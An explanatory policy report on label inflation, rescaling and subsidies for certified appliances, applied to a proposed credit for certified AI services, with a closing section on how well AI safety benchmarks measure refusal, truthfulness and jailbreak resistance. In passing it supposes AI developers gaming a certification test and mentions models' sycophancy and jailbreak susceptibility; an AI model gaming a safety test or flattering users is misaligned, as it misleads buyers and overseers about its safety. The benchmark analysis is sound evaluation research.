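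The finding that buyers gain from gaming depends on honest compliance being expensive. When Reynaert and Sallee assume that carmakers can save fuel for less than the fuel is worth to drivers, gaming costs buyers €375 per household. Gaming can also benefit buyers while defeating the purpose of the rule. In the main simulation, average fuel consumption ends up about 6% higher than under honest compliance, which more than cancels the 5% cut, and people also buy more cars. Reynaert and Sallee argue that gaming is good for society only where a rule is too strict.

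The argument is even weaker for a subsidy. When firms game a voluntary scheme, buyers gain the subsidy, which taxpayers fund, while the outsiders it was meant to protect get nothing. Gaming does not spare buyers a price rise, because a voluntary scheme forces no costs on anyone.

Partial improvement may also be less useful in AI safety than in fuel economy. A third of a promised cut in carbon emissions still provides a third of the benefit, but a safeguard that blocks only a third of the attacks it was certified to block may provide almost none, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. A government would also have to know how much of the improvement was real before deciding to tolerate any exaggeration. For cars, it could compare the official rating with the fuel that drivers actually bought.

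## Why do the top grades of a label fill up, and does redrawing the scale help?

Label inflation is well documented for the EU energy label, whose classes run from A (most efficient) to G. *Energy efficiency of White Goods in Europe* (Michel, Attali and Bush, 2015) tracks it in sales data from 2004 to 2014. When refrigerators first carried the label in 1995, class D represented what officials considered average efficiency. By 2004, 55% of the refrigerators sold were in class A.

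Manufacturers had made better refrigerators, but the EU had also banned most models in classes D, E and F in 1999. Banning the worst models raises the top class's share even if no product improves. If 40 of 100 models are in class A and officials ban the worst 20, class A's share of models rises from 40% to 50%.

### Adding classes above A

In 2003 the EU created classes A+ and A++ for refrigerators and freezers, which BEUC (2015), the European consumers' organisation, describes as an interim solution until a full revision of the scheme. *Revising EU energy label* (Arditi, Meli and Toulouse), a joint paper by the appliance makers' association and two environmental groups, reports that by 2008 washing machines, dishwashers and air conditioners were also crowding into class A. The EU could add more classes on top or rescale the label, which means redrawing the thresholds so that products are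 again spread across the classes.

Manufacturers saw new classes as a way to compete on efficiency without changing the label that shoppers knew. They had no official way to advertise that a machine was well above the class A threshold, and some were already selling washing machines as "A-10%" or "A-20%". In 2009 the Swedish government, which then chaired the EU's council of ministers, proposed a scale that could run up to A++++, with no duty to rescale.

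British and French retailers joined consumer and environmental groups in opposing the plan. Their joint statement, *When is an A not an A?* by ANEC, BEUC, BRC, EEB, FCD and WWF, argued for a closed A–G scale with mandatory rescaling. Otherwise, they warned, a class A product might be the worst on sale. The 2010 compromise allowed up to three classes above A and called for a review once a "significant proportion" of products reached the top two classes, without defining "significant".

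Adding a class is politically easier than rescaling because rescaling demotes products that have not changed. When the EU eventually rescaled, the European Commission's *In focus* (2020) explained that an A+++ refrigerator could become a C without becoming any less efficient. In its *Impact Assessment* (2015), the European Commission wrote that the option of adding plusses had undermined any compromise on rescaling. When the Commission suggested rescaling the television label in 2012, the reaction was that this would be premature without clear rules in the law.

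The plus classes also made labels harder to compare. A television maker could choose between scales running from A to G, A+ to F, A++ to E and A+++ to D, so class A could be the best grade on one television's label and the fourth-best on another's in the same shop.

By 2014, 95% of the washing machines sold in the EU were rated A+ or better (43% A+++, 21% A++ and 31% A+). The label still showed classes down to D, although manufacturers could no longer launch a washing machine below A+. An A+ machine therefore looked near the top of the scale but was in the lowest class still open to new models. Shoppers also cared less about the step from A+ to A+++ than about the step from C to A.

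### How much can a crowded label tell a buyer?

Information theory offers a way to measure what a label loses as it fills up. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fraction q of products pass a pass-or-fail label (the pass share), learning whether a particular product passed gives a buyer on average H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

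At a pass share of 50%, H is 1.00 bit. It falls to 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%.

The formula weights each result by how often it occurs. When 90% of products pass, a pass gives only 0.15 bits, because the buyer would have guessed it anyway. A fail gives 3.32 bits, but only one product in ten fails, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. These figures are upper limits on what a buyer can learn about quality from the label, and the buyer learns less if some bad products pass. The formula is symmetrical, so a label that only 10% of products earn also carries 0.47 bits, which means a test can be too hard as well as too easy.

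For a label with several tiers, the calculation adds −p log₂ p for each tier, where p is the tier's share of the market. Seven equally full tiers would give 2.81 bits. The 2014 washing-machine label, which had plus classes above A, gave about 1.7. The plus classes worked in this narrow sense, because if those machines had been graded A under the same thresholds, nearly every machine would have had the same grade and the label would have given buyers almost no information.

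But the number of bits measures only how finely a label sorts products, and the differences may not be worth knowing. The plus classes for washing machines were only 12% to 13% apart, which Michel and colleagues note is barely more than the measurement tolerance, so a machine could move up a class with little real improvement. The best machine on the market beat the A+++ threshold by more than 50% but got the same grade as one that just reached it.

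### The 2017 law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) restored the A–G scale, and the first rescaled labels appeared in shops in March 2021. For each new or rescaled label, the Commission must set the thresholds so that it expects no product to be in class A at the start and expects at least ten years to pass before a majority of models reach it. If it expects technology to develop faster than usual, classes A and B must both start empty.

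The law also replaced "significant proportion" with numbers. The Commission must review a label with a view to rescaling if it expects further technological development and estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B together. It does not have to rescale the label after the review. Consumer groups had wanted an earlier trigger. BEUC's *Simplifying the EU Energy Label* proposed rescaling once class A held 25% of products sold or 35% of those put on the market.

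Either trigger would come early enough if rescaling were quick. With 30% of products in class A, knowing whether a product is in that class still gives a buyer 0.88 bits of information. But the law gives the European Commission 36 months to finish its review study, counted from the date it estimates that a trigger has been met. In 2015 the Commission said the steps after a preparatory study take about 20 months. Manufacturers and shops then need time to prepare, and the law set this at 12 months for the first group of rescaled labels. If a future revision takes as long, the new label will appear more than five years after the trigger.

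The Commission may also not know when the trigger has been reached, because the trigger depends on sales. Suppliers have to enter every model in the EU's product database but do not have to report how many they sell. The sales figures have to come from another source, and Michel and colleagues bought theirs from a market research company.

### What happened after 2021

The new scale worked as designed for dishwashers but not for washing machines or televisions. For *Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union*, Schischke, Berwald and colleagues counted models on a German price-comparison website in April and May 2021, soon after the labels appeared. None of the 819 dishwashers was in class A, 1% were in class B, and the largest group, 39%, was in class E. Of the 748 washing machines, 18% were already in class A and 24% in class B. Of the 825 televisions,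 70% were in class G, although officials had expected only 12% of standard displays to be there.

The count covers one country, weights every model equally and leaves out old stock that shops could still sell with the former label. That stock was probably less efficient on average, so the 18% may be somewhat high for all the machines in the shops. Even so, class A was not empty, possibly because the EU settled the thresholds in March 2019, which gave manufacturers two years to design machines to meet them. Officials may also have based their forecasts on old market data, since the revisions completed in 2019 had taken four to five years.

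The European Commission reported that by June 2026, 90% of the washing-machine models in the database had reached class A, within six years of the 2019 revision. The law had aimed for at least ten years to pass before half of the models did. Such a label gives a buyer at most 0.73 bits of information, however the other 10% of models are spread over the remaining classes. That is less than half of what the A+++ label gave in 2014, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is based on models and the second on sales.

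Electronic displays have the opposite problem. Officials had expected class B models in 2023 and class A models in 2026, but 25% of registered displays are still in class G. The Commission thinks demand for larger screens and higher resolution is probably part of the reason. The distribution of refrigerators, dishwashers and light sources across the classes has largely developed as planned.

Most of the EU's labels have not been rescaled. By June 2026, six of the 15 label groups had been revised and two new labels had been introduced. The law's general deadline was August 2023, but air conditioners, ovens and several other products still have their old labels. The Commission blames the delay on court cases, the pandemic, the energy crisis and the work of building the database, among other things. The law lets boilers and other heaters keep the plus classes until 2030, which ANEC and BEUC's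 *Good for consumers and good for the environment* (2017) lists as the law's main drawback for consumers.

Until then, a household replacing its boiler and washing machine has to know that A is an ordinary grade for boilers and the top grade for washing machines. In November 2026, EU ministers agreed a negotiating position on changes to the law. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens energy and tyre labelling rules, targets supply chain accountability* (2026) reports that this position would let suppliers provide labels more flexibly and spare them from entering the same data twice.

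### Raising the bar, or dating the grade

ENERGY STAR has a single threshold and has generally raised it faster. Under the EPA's guiding principles, officials usually consider a revision when labelled products reach about half of a category's sales. They then look for a threshold that roughly a quarter of the models on sale can meet. When 25% to 50% of products pass, the label provides 0.81 to 1.00 bits of information, close to the 1-bit maximum for a pass-or-fail label. US law requires 270 days' notice by default before a new requirement takes effect.

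When the EPA tightened the standard in April 2008, many refrigerators lost the label and would have lost any subsidy tied to it. Quick revisions therefore make it harder for a manufacturer to know whether a product will still qualify when it reaches the shops. With 270 days' notice, a company can change which existing models it promotes but may not have time to design a new one.

The 50% trigger is also only a guideline, and it can understate how easy a standard has become to meet because it counts only products that carry the label. Most of the unlabelled electronics that the EPA's auditors tested in 2009 also met the standard.

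Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, deals with the problem by putting the test year on each rating and marking old ratings as expired. It toughens the tests every few years and publishes the new protocols beforehand. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, with largely the same design. Both ratings were accurate, because each was based on the standards of its year.

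Putting a date on each rating removes much of the conflict over rescaling. Officials can raise the requirements without declaring that earlier grades were wrong, and manufacturers keep the grades they earned until those grades expire. Until the older rating expires, however, buyers have to know that a four-star car from this year may be safer than a five-star car from six years ago. Publishing the test protocols early lets carmakers plan real improvements, but it also gives them longer to prepare for those exact tests.

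In 2013 Arditi and colleagues suggested printing a dated benchmark on the EU energy label, so that shoppers could compare a product with the best one available at that time. They also proposed a scale that ran towards zero consumption, which would not need redrawing as products improved because zero is fixed. The Commission later compared several layouts, including a scale from 0 to 100. It chose A–G because it expected letters to influence buyers most, and accepted that the scale would need redrawing.

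### When is a full top tier a success?

A full top tier can mean that products have become much better, that the test was easy, or that manufacturers have learned to game it. The grades alone cannot show which of these happened. The EU's sales data suggest that refrigerators and washing machines reached the top grades for different reasons.

The average declared electricity use of refrigerators sold in the EU fell by 25% between 2004 and 2014, while their size hardly changed and the declaration rules stayed the same. These were manufacturers' figures, not measurements in kitchens, so tuning for the test could explain some of the fall. Still, the fall suggests that most refrigerators earned their better grades by using less electricity.

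Washing machines did not follow this pattern at first. From 2006 to 2010 their average declared energy use stayed at around 226 kilowatt-hours a year, yet by 2010 about 60% of the machines sold beat the class A threshold by at least 10%. The machines had become larger. In 2004 nearly all of them held 6 kilograms of laundry or less, and by 2014 more than half held at least 7.

Until 2011, a washing machine's grade depended on its electricity use per kilogram of capacity, and class A required 0.19 kilowatt-hours or less. A 6-kilogram machine that just qualified used 1.14 kilowatt-hours for a full load. An 8-kilogram machine that used 0.17 per kilogram scored about 10% better, but a full load took 1.36 kilowatt-hours, 19% more. The larger machine saves electricity only if its owner runs fewer, larger loads.

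Manufacturers also declare the capacity themselves, because there is no standard for measuring it. In 2014 nearly half of the machines sold in Portugal were in class A+++, a larger share than in the EU as a whole. Yet their average declared use was 196 kilowatt-hours a year, against 185 across the EU. A Portuguese product expert told Michel and colleagues that people there wash rather small loads but buy large machines because shops offer almost no small ones.

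Average use did fall after 2011, when a new test included half loads and cooler washes. The new test accounts for some of the fall, but Michel and colleagues conclude that manufacturers also made the tested programmes more efficient. The EU changed the test again for the 2021 label, to reflect how people load their machines, but large machines still got better grades on average. Real savings, larger drums or both may therefore explain why 90% of models are now in class A, and the database cannot separate the two effects.

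The formula for H(q) does not distinguish them either. Suppose that 90% of products are certified in each of two markets. In one, the test is accurate, so all certified products are good. In the other, only half of all products are good, and the test passes all of those and 80% of the bad ones. H is 0.47 bits in both markets, but in the second a certified product has a 56% chance of being good, only slightly above the 50% for a product picked at random, and the certificate gives only 0.11 bits of information about quality.

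The right response also differs. If products in the first market have little room left to improve, the subsidy has achieved its purpose and the government can end it. To keep the gains, the government can make the standard a legal minimum, as the EU did for refrigerators when it banned new models below A+. The EPA ended the ENERGY STAR label for most light bulbs in 2024, after efficient LEDs had taken over the market. If products could still get much better, rescaling gives manufacturers a new target.

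Rescaling would do little good in the second market, because a higher threshold on the same flawed test would favour the manufacturers best at passing it. Officials would have to fix the test first. The EU's trigger for rescaling requires the Commission to ask whether further progress is likely, but not whether the progress so far was real.

Evidence of how products perform outside the test would help a government decide, and meters in homes could record it as fuel cards did for cars. It would also help to know what share of products passed before the subsidy was announced. If 85% already met the standard and 90% do now, the subsidy can have brought at most a small number of products up to it, however full the top tier looks.

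The public might want 99% of products to pass a safety certification. Each result would then give buyers only 0.08 bits of information on average, but a failure would give them 6.6 bits, which is a strong warning. However, passing would no longer be a good reason to pay a subsidy, because nearly every purchase would qualify.

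## Do buyers respond to labels, and who ends up with the subsidy?

A subsidy for certified products changes what people buy only if some buyers choose differently because of the certificate or the money. Most European shoppers say energy labels influence them. Sales records show smaller effects, and in one large US rebate program most of the money went to people who would have bought a labelled appliance anyway.

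### What shoppers say and what they buy

In a 2024 EU poll, 75% of people said the energy label directly influences which home appliances they buy. The European Commission's 2026 report on the label describes a survey of 20,073 people in ten countries who had bought a labelled product in the previous two years. More than 90% found the label easy to understand, and 62% said they had used the energy information at the top. Around 90% of recent buyers of large household appliances who had seen the label said they had used it when deciding.

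These answers show that people know the label, but not how often it changed a purchase. A buyer can check the label, see that the machine they already wanted is in class B, and buy it as planned. *Socioeconomic Determinants of Awareness of Energy Labels* (Barahona-Varon, Doganoglu and Grzybowski, 2025) found that in some EU countries, even the highest awareness of the label does not make it influence purchases much more.

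Choice experiments come a little closer to real shopping. Participants choose between invented products that differ in price, label and other features, and researchers infer from those choices how much participants value the label. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen ran one on televisions when the EU was about to add the plus classes above A. Half the participants saw the A–G label and half saw the new classes, and the A–G label influenced their choices more. The sample was small, as the 2,244 observations appear to be repeated choices by only 187 people. In interviews described in CLASP's *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*, A+++ also motivated shoppers less than A had, and about 30% of them disliked the new scale.

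Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, tested the EU label's return to an A–G scale on 1,099 people in Germany. Each person made six choices between two refrigerators. People who saw the old label would pay €331 more for an A+++ model than for an A+ model, the lowest class still on sale. People who saw the new label would pay €564 more for a B than for a G, although these were the same refrigerators. At typical prices, the new label raised the top models' predicted market share from 37% to 53%. The gain disappeared when people saw both labels together, as some shoppers did during the changeover.

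Nobody in this experiment spent any money, and people tend to overstate what they would pay. Faure and colleagues argue that this matters less for comparing labels than for estimating how much people would pay. Their study was an online experiment they ran in 2018, although the Commission's report describes it as based on market data from 2021.

Actual sales show a smaller effect. Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, studied refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. After the new label arrived in March 2021, the average energy use of the refrigerators people bought fell by 3% to 4%, adjusted for size and other features, but other causes may have contributed. To isolate the label's effect, they estimated a demand model and simulated putting the new label on the refrigerators on sale in February 2021. In the simulation,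 the average energy use of refrigerators bought fell by between 0.7% (France) and 2.2% (Germany).

The same model suggests that stronger measures would save more energy. Subsidising efficient refrigerators and taxing inefficient ones, by enough to offset buyers' neglect of electricity costs, would cut energy use by 1.8% to 4.7%. Banning classes F and G would cut it by 10% to 16%, but would raise prices by 6% to 9%.

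The label simulation keeps the range of refrigerators fixed, so it leaves out anything manufacturers did to earn a better grade. Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, found that EU labels changed both what people bought and what manufacturers offered. Sales concentrated around the thresholds, and a new group of products emerged at the highest threshold. A label that directly influences few shoppers can still change the market if manufacturers expect it to matter.

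### When a logo replaces the sums

Refrigerators in US shops carry an EnergyGuide label showing their yearly electricity use and estimated running cost, and those that qualify also carry the ENERGY STAR logo. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used about 137,000 purchases at a large retailer between 2008 and 2011 to work out which information buyers relied on. Buyers who rely on the logo respond when a model loses it, as many models did when the standard tightened in 2008. Buyers who work out running costs respond to the local price of electricity, which varies by county.

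By this estimate, 10% to 21% of buyers relied on the logo, 34% to 56% relied on running costs, and 27% to 45% ignored both, depending on their income. Buyers who relied on the logo would pay $163 to $430 for it, on top of the value of the energy saved. In a simpler model that treats all buyers in an income group as alike, the logo is worth only $30 to $57. The three groups come from a statistical model of purchases, not from a survey of buyers.

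Houde cannot tell whether people pay extra for certified refrigerators because they like to do good or because they wrongly assume that these refrigerators are better in other ways. The answer would matter for AI because much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people other than the buyer, whereas an efficient refrigerator saves its owner money. Buyers might pay for a benefit to others if they like to do good, but might not if they only want a better product.

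A simple logo can also lead buyers to overlook running costs. To calculate these accurately, a buyer has to look up the local electricity price and multiply it by the electricity the machine will use over its lifetime. Suppose two certified refrigerators use 400 and 500 kilowatt-hours a year. At the average price in Houde's data, 11.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the second costs about $200 more to run over 18 years. A buyer who would otherwise have worked this out may see the logo on both and skip the calculation.

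In Houde's simulation, buyers would be $5 to $12 better off without the logo. The amount is small, and the simulation treats the extra that people pay for the logo as a mistake. It also holds products and prices fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of refrigerators that manufacturers improved to earn the logo.

Crowding out does more harm when the certificate is wrong, because buyers who rely on it have stopped checking for themselves. A hospital that would have tried out a chatbot on its own cases might skip that step once the chatbot has a government certificate. If the certificate is wrong, the hospital is then worse off than if there had been none. Even buyers who do check may be misled if their figures come from the same test as the certificate. When the 21 wrongly tested refrigerator models lost their logo in 2010, shops also had to replace the yellow labels that showed their energy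 use.

Labels may work better if they show the measured result next to the grade. *Consumer inattention, heuristic thinking and the role of energy labels* reports a choice experiment with about 5,000 households, in which most participants valued a better efficiency class at more than the energy it saved was worth. When the EU label also showed the yearly running cost, more of them chose efficient products. An AI certificate could show the share of test attacks that succeeded next to the grade.

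### Where the rebate money went

The best evidence on the effects of tying subsidies to a label comes from the 2009 stimulus act's state rebates for ENERGY STAR appliances. States started their programs at different times, so *Consumers’ Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs* (Houde and Aldy, 2017) could compare a national retailer's sales in states with and without an active rebate. For 13 states, it also had data on how many of the retailer's customers claimed the rebate.

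A study of appliance rebates found that about 70% of claimants would have bought a certified appliance in the same period without the rebate. Another 15% to 20% only changed when they bought, mostly by waiting a few weeks for the program to open. A $100 rebate raised refrigerator sales by 14% in the first week, but sales had been 2% to 4% below normal in the weeks before. When the three months before and after each program are included, the rebates had no detectable effect on total sales, the share of certified appliances or energy use.

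People who only changed the date of their purchase would have bought a certified appliance anyway, so they count as inframarginal buyers. With them included, the inframarginal share was 92% for refrigerators, 90.5% for clothes washers and 86% for dishwashers. Houde and Aldy point to similar results from a rebate program for refrigerators and air conditioners in Mexico and one for heat pumps in Maryland.

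Even buyers who switched to certified refrigerators saved less energy than the standard suggests. A certified refrigerator had to use at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum for its size and type, but the ones they bought used only about 12% less than uncertified models. The legal maximum is higher for larger refrigerators, and these buyers chose models about 8% larger. An AI certificate could have the same flaw if it allowed more capable models more failures, because the credit might then lead buyers to choose models whose failures do more damage.

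Consultants for the Department of Energy estimated that each refrigerator rebate saved 116 kilowatt-hours a year. Houde and Aldy could not reproduce that figure even by assuming that every claimant had switched and had replaced an old refrigerator five years early. They estimated that the refrigerator rebates cost $1.10 for each kilowatt-hour saved, compared with about 6 cents in programs run by electricity companies.

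### What one extra purchase costs

If N people claim a subsidy of s dollars each, the government pays sN. When a fraction m of them are inframarginal, the subsidy causes only (1 − m)N extra purchases of certified products, so each extra purchase costs

s / (1 − m).

A $100 subsidy costs $333 per extra purchase if m is 70%, $667 if m is 85% and $1,250 if m is 92%.

The average refrigerator rebate was $128. With m at 92%, the states paid $1,600 for each extra certified refrigerator, while claimants paid an average of $1,112 per refrigerator. The cost per extra purchase also exceeded the average price for clothes washers ($1,126 against $698) and dishwashers ($596 against $543). The states would have spent less by giving free appliances to the households that switched, if they could have identified them.

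As more products pass, m should rise. Suppose a share q of purchases would go to certified products without a subsidy, the subsidy persuades a fraction c of the remaining buyers, and everyone who buys a certified product claims. Then

m = q / (q + c(1 − q)).

With c at 10%, a $100 subsidy has these costs:

| Certified share of purchases without the subsidy (q) | Inframarginal share (m) | Cost per extra purchase |
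|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77% | $433 |
| 50% | 91% | $1,100 |
| 75% | 97% | $3,100 |
| 90% | 99% | $9,100 |

In the US rebates, m did not rise in this way. It was lowest for dishwashers, although 75% of those sold already carried the label, compared with 46% of refrigerators. This is probably because the formula assumes everyone claims the rebate, whereas only 11% to 14% of the appliance buyers in the 13 states did. If every buyer of a certified appliance had claimed and the number of switchers had stayed the same, m would have been about 98% for all three appliances. An AI credit deducted automatically from the bill would be closer to that case.

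An automatic credit might also persuade more people, because they wouldn't have to fill in a form. Still, a c of 10% looks high. Houde and Aldy's figures imply that rebates persuaded roughly 2% to 6% of the people who would otherwise have bought an uncertified appliance. Those rebates averaged 12% to 15% of the purchase price, somewhat more than the 10% credit Arbel proposes for AI services.

Suppose businesses spend $10 billion a year on AI services, $7.5 billion of it with providers that are already certified. If a 10% credit moves a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion to certified providers, certified sales rise to $7.75 billion and the credit costs $775 million. The government therefore pays $3.10 for every dollar of spending that moves.

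This calculation leaves out how providers respond to the credit. The state appliance programs lasted 26 weeks on average, which gave manufacturers little time to design anything new, but an AI credit might last for years. Suppose a provider with 30% of the market makes its model safer in order to qualify. A study of buyers would find that nobody had switched providers, so the credit would look wasted under the formula even though 30% of purchases had become safer. The study would find the same result if the provider had gamed the test instead, in which case the money would have been wasted.

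### Can sellers keep part of the credit?

A seller can capture some or all of a credit paid to buyers by raising its price. If a certified provider that charges $10 per million tokens raises its price to $10.50, its customers pay $9.45 after a 10% credit. Of the $1.05 the government spends, customers get 55 cents and the provider gets 50 cents.

How far the price can rise depends on competition. If only one provider is certified and its rivals charge $10, it can charge up to $11.11 before its customers pay more than they would elsewhere. At $11.11, it keeps the whole credit. That profit would give the rivals a strong reason to get certified too. If several certified providers compete on price, customers should keep most of the credit.

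Evidence from other markets is mixed on whether subsidies and labels raise prices. In Houde and Aldy's data, the retailer set prices nationally, so a rebate in one state did not raise prices there. A nationwide AI credit would not have that protection. They also cite research that links subsidies for business investment to higher equipment prices, and another study that found no such effect for short-lived tax breaks. Kesselring found no price premium for better energy classes in the EU and attributes this to competition among manufacturers. Houde's work on manufacturers found a small premium for ENERGY STAR refrigerators in the United States.

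### From refrigerators to AI services

Security labels for connected devices, such as home cameras, are a closer parallel to AI than energy labels are, because buyers cannot easily check security for themselves and a hacked device can harm other people. In choice experiments, people have generally preferred devices with a security label and said they would pay more for them. But these choices were hypothetical, like those in the refrigerator experiments.

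The US Cyber Trust Mark could have provided sales data. The Federal Communications Commission approved this voluntary label for connected home devices in 2024, but UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025. No product appears to have carried the mark by then. There also seem to be no purchase data for any AI safety certificate.

Many buyers under an AI credit would be businesses, and most of the appliance research covers households. The Commission's survey did include 123 professional users of commercial refrigerators, and the label helped in about 80% of cases, but this again is only what buyers say. A company that spends millions on AI can pay staff to test models and compare prices, so it may depend less on a simple certificate than a household does. But its lawyers or insurers may insist on certified products. The company would then buy certified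 products even without a credit, so the credit would be wasted on it.

Switching AI providers also costs a business more than choosing a different refrigerator costs a shopper. Suppose switching requires $20,000 of software work. A company that spends $50,000 a year on AI would recover that in four years from a 10% credit worth $5,000 a year. A company that spends $5 million would receive $500,000 a year and recover it in about two weeks if the work cost the same, though a large company probably has more software to change. The credit would most influence companies choosing a provider for the first time.

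The person who picks the AI service may not benefit from the credit either. Houde left renters out of his refrigerator study because some of them do not pay their electricity bills and so have little reason to care about running costs. In a large company, engineers may choose the model while the tax department claims the credit, and the engineers may not know about it.

A government could measure how buyers respond to the credit before committing much money. It could offer the credit to randomly chosen companies for a year and compare their purchases with those of companies that got no offer. If half of companies would choose a certified provider anyway and the credit raised that to 55%, a trial with about 1,600 companies in each group would probably detect the difference. The trial would not show whether providers make their models safer in response, because a year-long offer to 1,600 companies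 is too small to change what a large developer builds.

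## Can today's benchmarks measure the safety a certificate would promise?

A refrigerator's electricity use is one physical quantity that any laboratory with a meter can measure in the same unit. "Safe AI" covers several different properties: refusing to help with crimes, resisting people who try to trick the model, telling the truth, working reliably, and following instructions when the model acts on its own as an agent. Benchmarks can measure some of these separately, at least for chatbots, but they are a much weaker basis for one overall safety grade.

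Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score reflects what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity, because a pupil who is good at mathematics but reads poorly can fail it. An AI safety certificate based on a test with the same flaw could mislead buyers even if every developer took the test honestly.

### One score for several behaviours

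*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks covering six risks, including violence, fraud and discrimination, into a public ranking that gives each language model one overall score. Four of the five benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the ranking's results for 81 models to check whether those four benchmarks measure a single tendency to refuse. Three had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, with nearly every model passing nearly every item, so they can barely distinguish between current models (a problem called saturation). Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, could still distinguish between them.

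HarmBench has about 200 direct harmful requests, 100 that come with a longer text, and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted material. If one tendency to refuse drives all the results, the chance that a model passes an item should follow a formula such as

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strict models from lax ones. σ turns any number into a probability. Stewart and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%. They then gave each model three values of θ, one for each type of request, and compared the predictions.

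Three values of θ worked better than one in all five random splits of the data. The best formula with a single θ, which also allowed for lucky passes, gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of 72%, compared with 77% for three values. Grouping the items into seven subjects instead worked about equally well, so the audit does not show how many tendencies there are.

Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from those with a longer text raised the typical probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%. That comparison also left out the allowance for lucky passes, and on the full test that allowance had closed about 70% of the gap. There is therefore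 a strong case for scoring copyright separately but a weak one for splitting the other two types.

Suppose two models each pass 268 of HarmBench's 400 items, or 67%. The first passes 240 of the 300 harmful-request items and 28 of the 100 copyright items, while the second passes 180 and 88. A certificate with a 65% threshold would treat them alike, although the second model complies with twice as many harmful requests. Combining different types of request in one score can also blur comparisons between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability still differed on 13 items, but they differed on only one when each type of request was scored separately.

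An overall grade can be useful, as a university degree is, even though it averages different subjects. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the grade cannot support a claim about any one of the areas it combines. The audit is also limited. It covers one version of one ranking, and it used two AI models to judge the responses, counting a pass only when both gave full marks.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found the same problem between benchmarks in a wider comparison, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so you can barely predict whether a model repeats common misconceptions from how readily it refuses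 dangerous requests.

### The same answers, scored five ways

Unlike an electricity meter reading, a safety score depends on someone's judgment of whether an AI model's answers are harmful. Most benchmarks leave this judgment to a scorer, usually another AI model with written instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks based on AI providers' usage policies and used each one's scorer to judge answers to every benchmark's prompts. The scorers all judged the same set of answers, collected once from 13 open models, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

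The differences were large. This is how the five scorers rated the models' answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer taken from | What it mainly looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Help that violates a policy | 29% |
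| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

If a certificate allowed at most 20% unsafe answers, the average model here would pass with JailbreakBench's scorer and fail with the other four.

Changing the scorer shifted a model's unsafe rate by a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because it covers so few models. The effect on rankings matters more for a certificate. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but a model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. A certification threshold usually falls in the middle of the market, where these rankings were least stable.

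The models were small, and three had been modified to remove refusals, so the spread may differ among leading commercial services. A certifier could also avoid the inconsistency by using one scorer for everyone. That would make the results comparable, but the certifier would still have to defend its choice of scorer, because the scorer determines which answers count as safe.

### Safety scores that track capability

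Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 ordinary capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

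About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 82% for a test of moral knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. By comparison, the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves was 67.5%. More capable models tended to do worse on some other safety tests. Correlations ranged from −28% to −43% for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals. The correlation was −67% for a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and between −81% and −88% for a test that counts knowledge useful for making weapons as unsafe.

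A truthful model is still better than an untruthful one, whatever made it truthful. But developers already spend heavily on capability, so a credit tied to a score that rises with capability would pay them for improvements they were going to make anyway, much as appliance rebates went to people who would have bought the same refrigerator without one. It would also favour the developers who can afford the largest models.

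These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and no study of similar breadth appears to have repeated the calculation on 2026 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that truthfulness and refusal vary separately, which fits the earlier pattern, but their factors do not include capability. In December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index and plotted it against its measure of intelligence, so data for a new test are accumulating. A certifier could follow Ren and colleagues' advice and publish how strongly each test it uses correlates with capability.

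### How AILuminate turns a score into a grade

AILuminate is the closest thing AI buyers have to a safety grade. It is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. Its safety test covers 12 hazards, from violent crime to bad legal advice. Developers can practise on 12,000 public prompts per language, and the official test uses another 12,000 that stay private.

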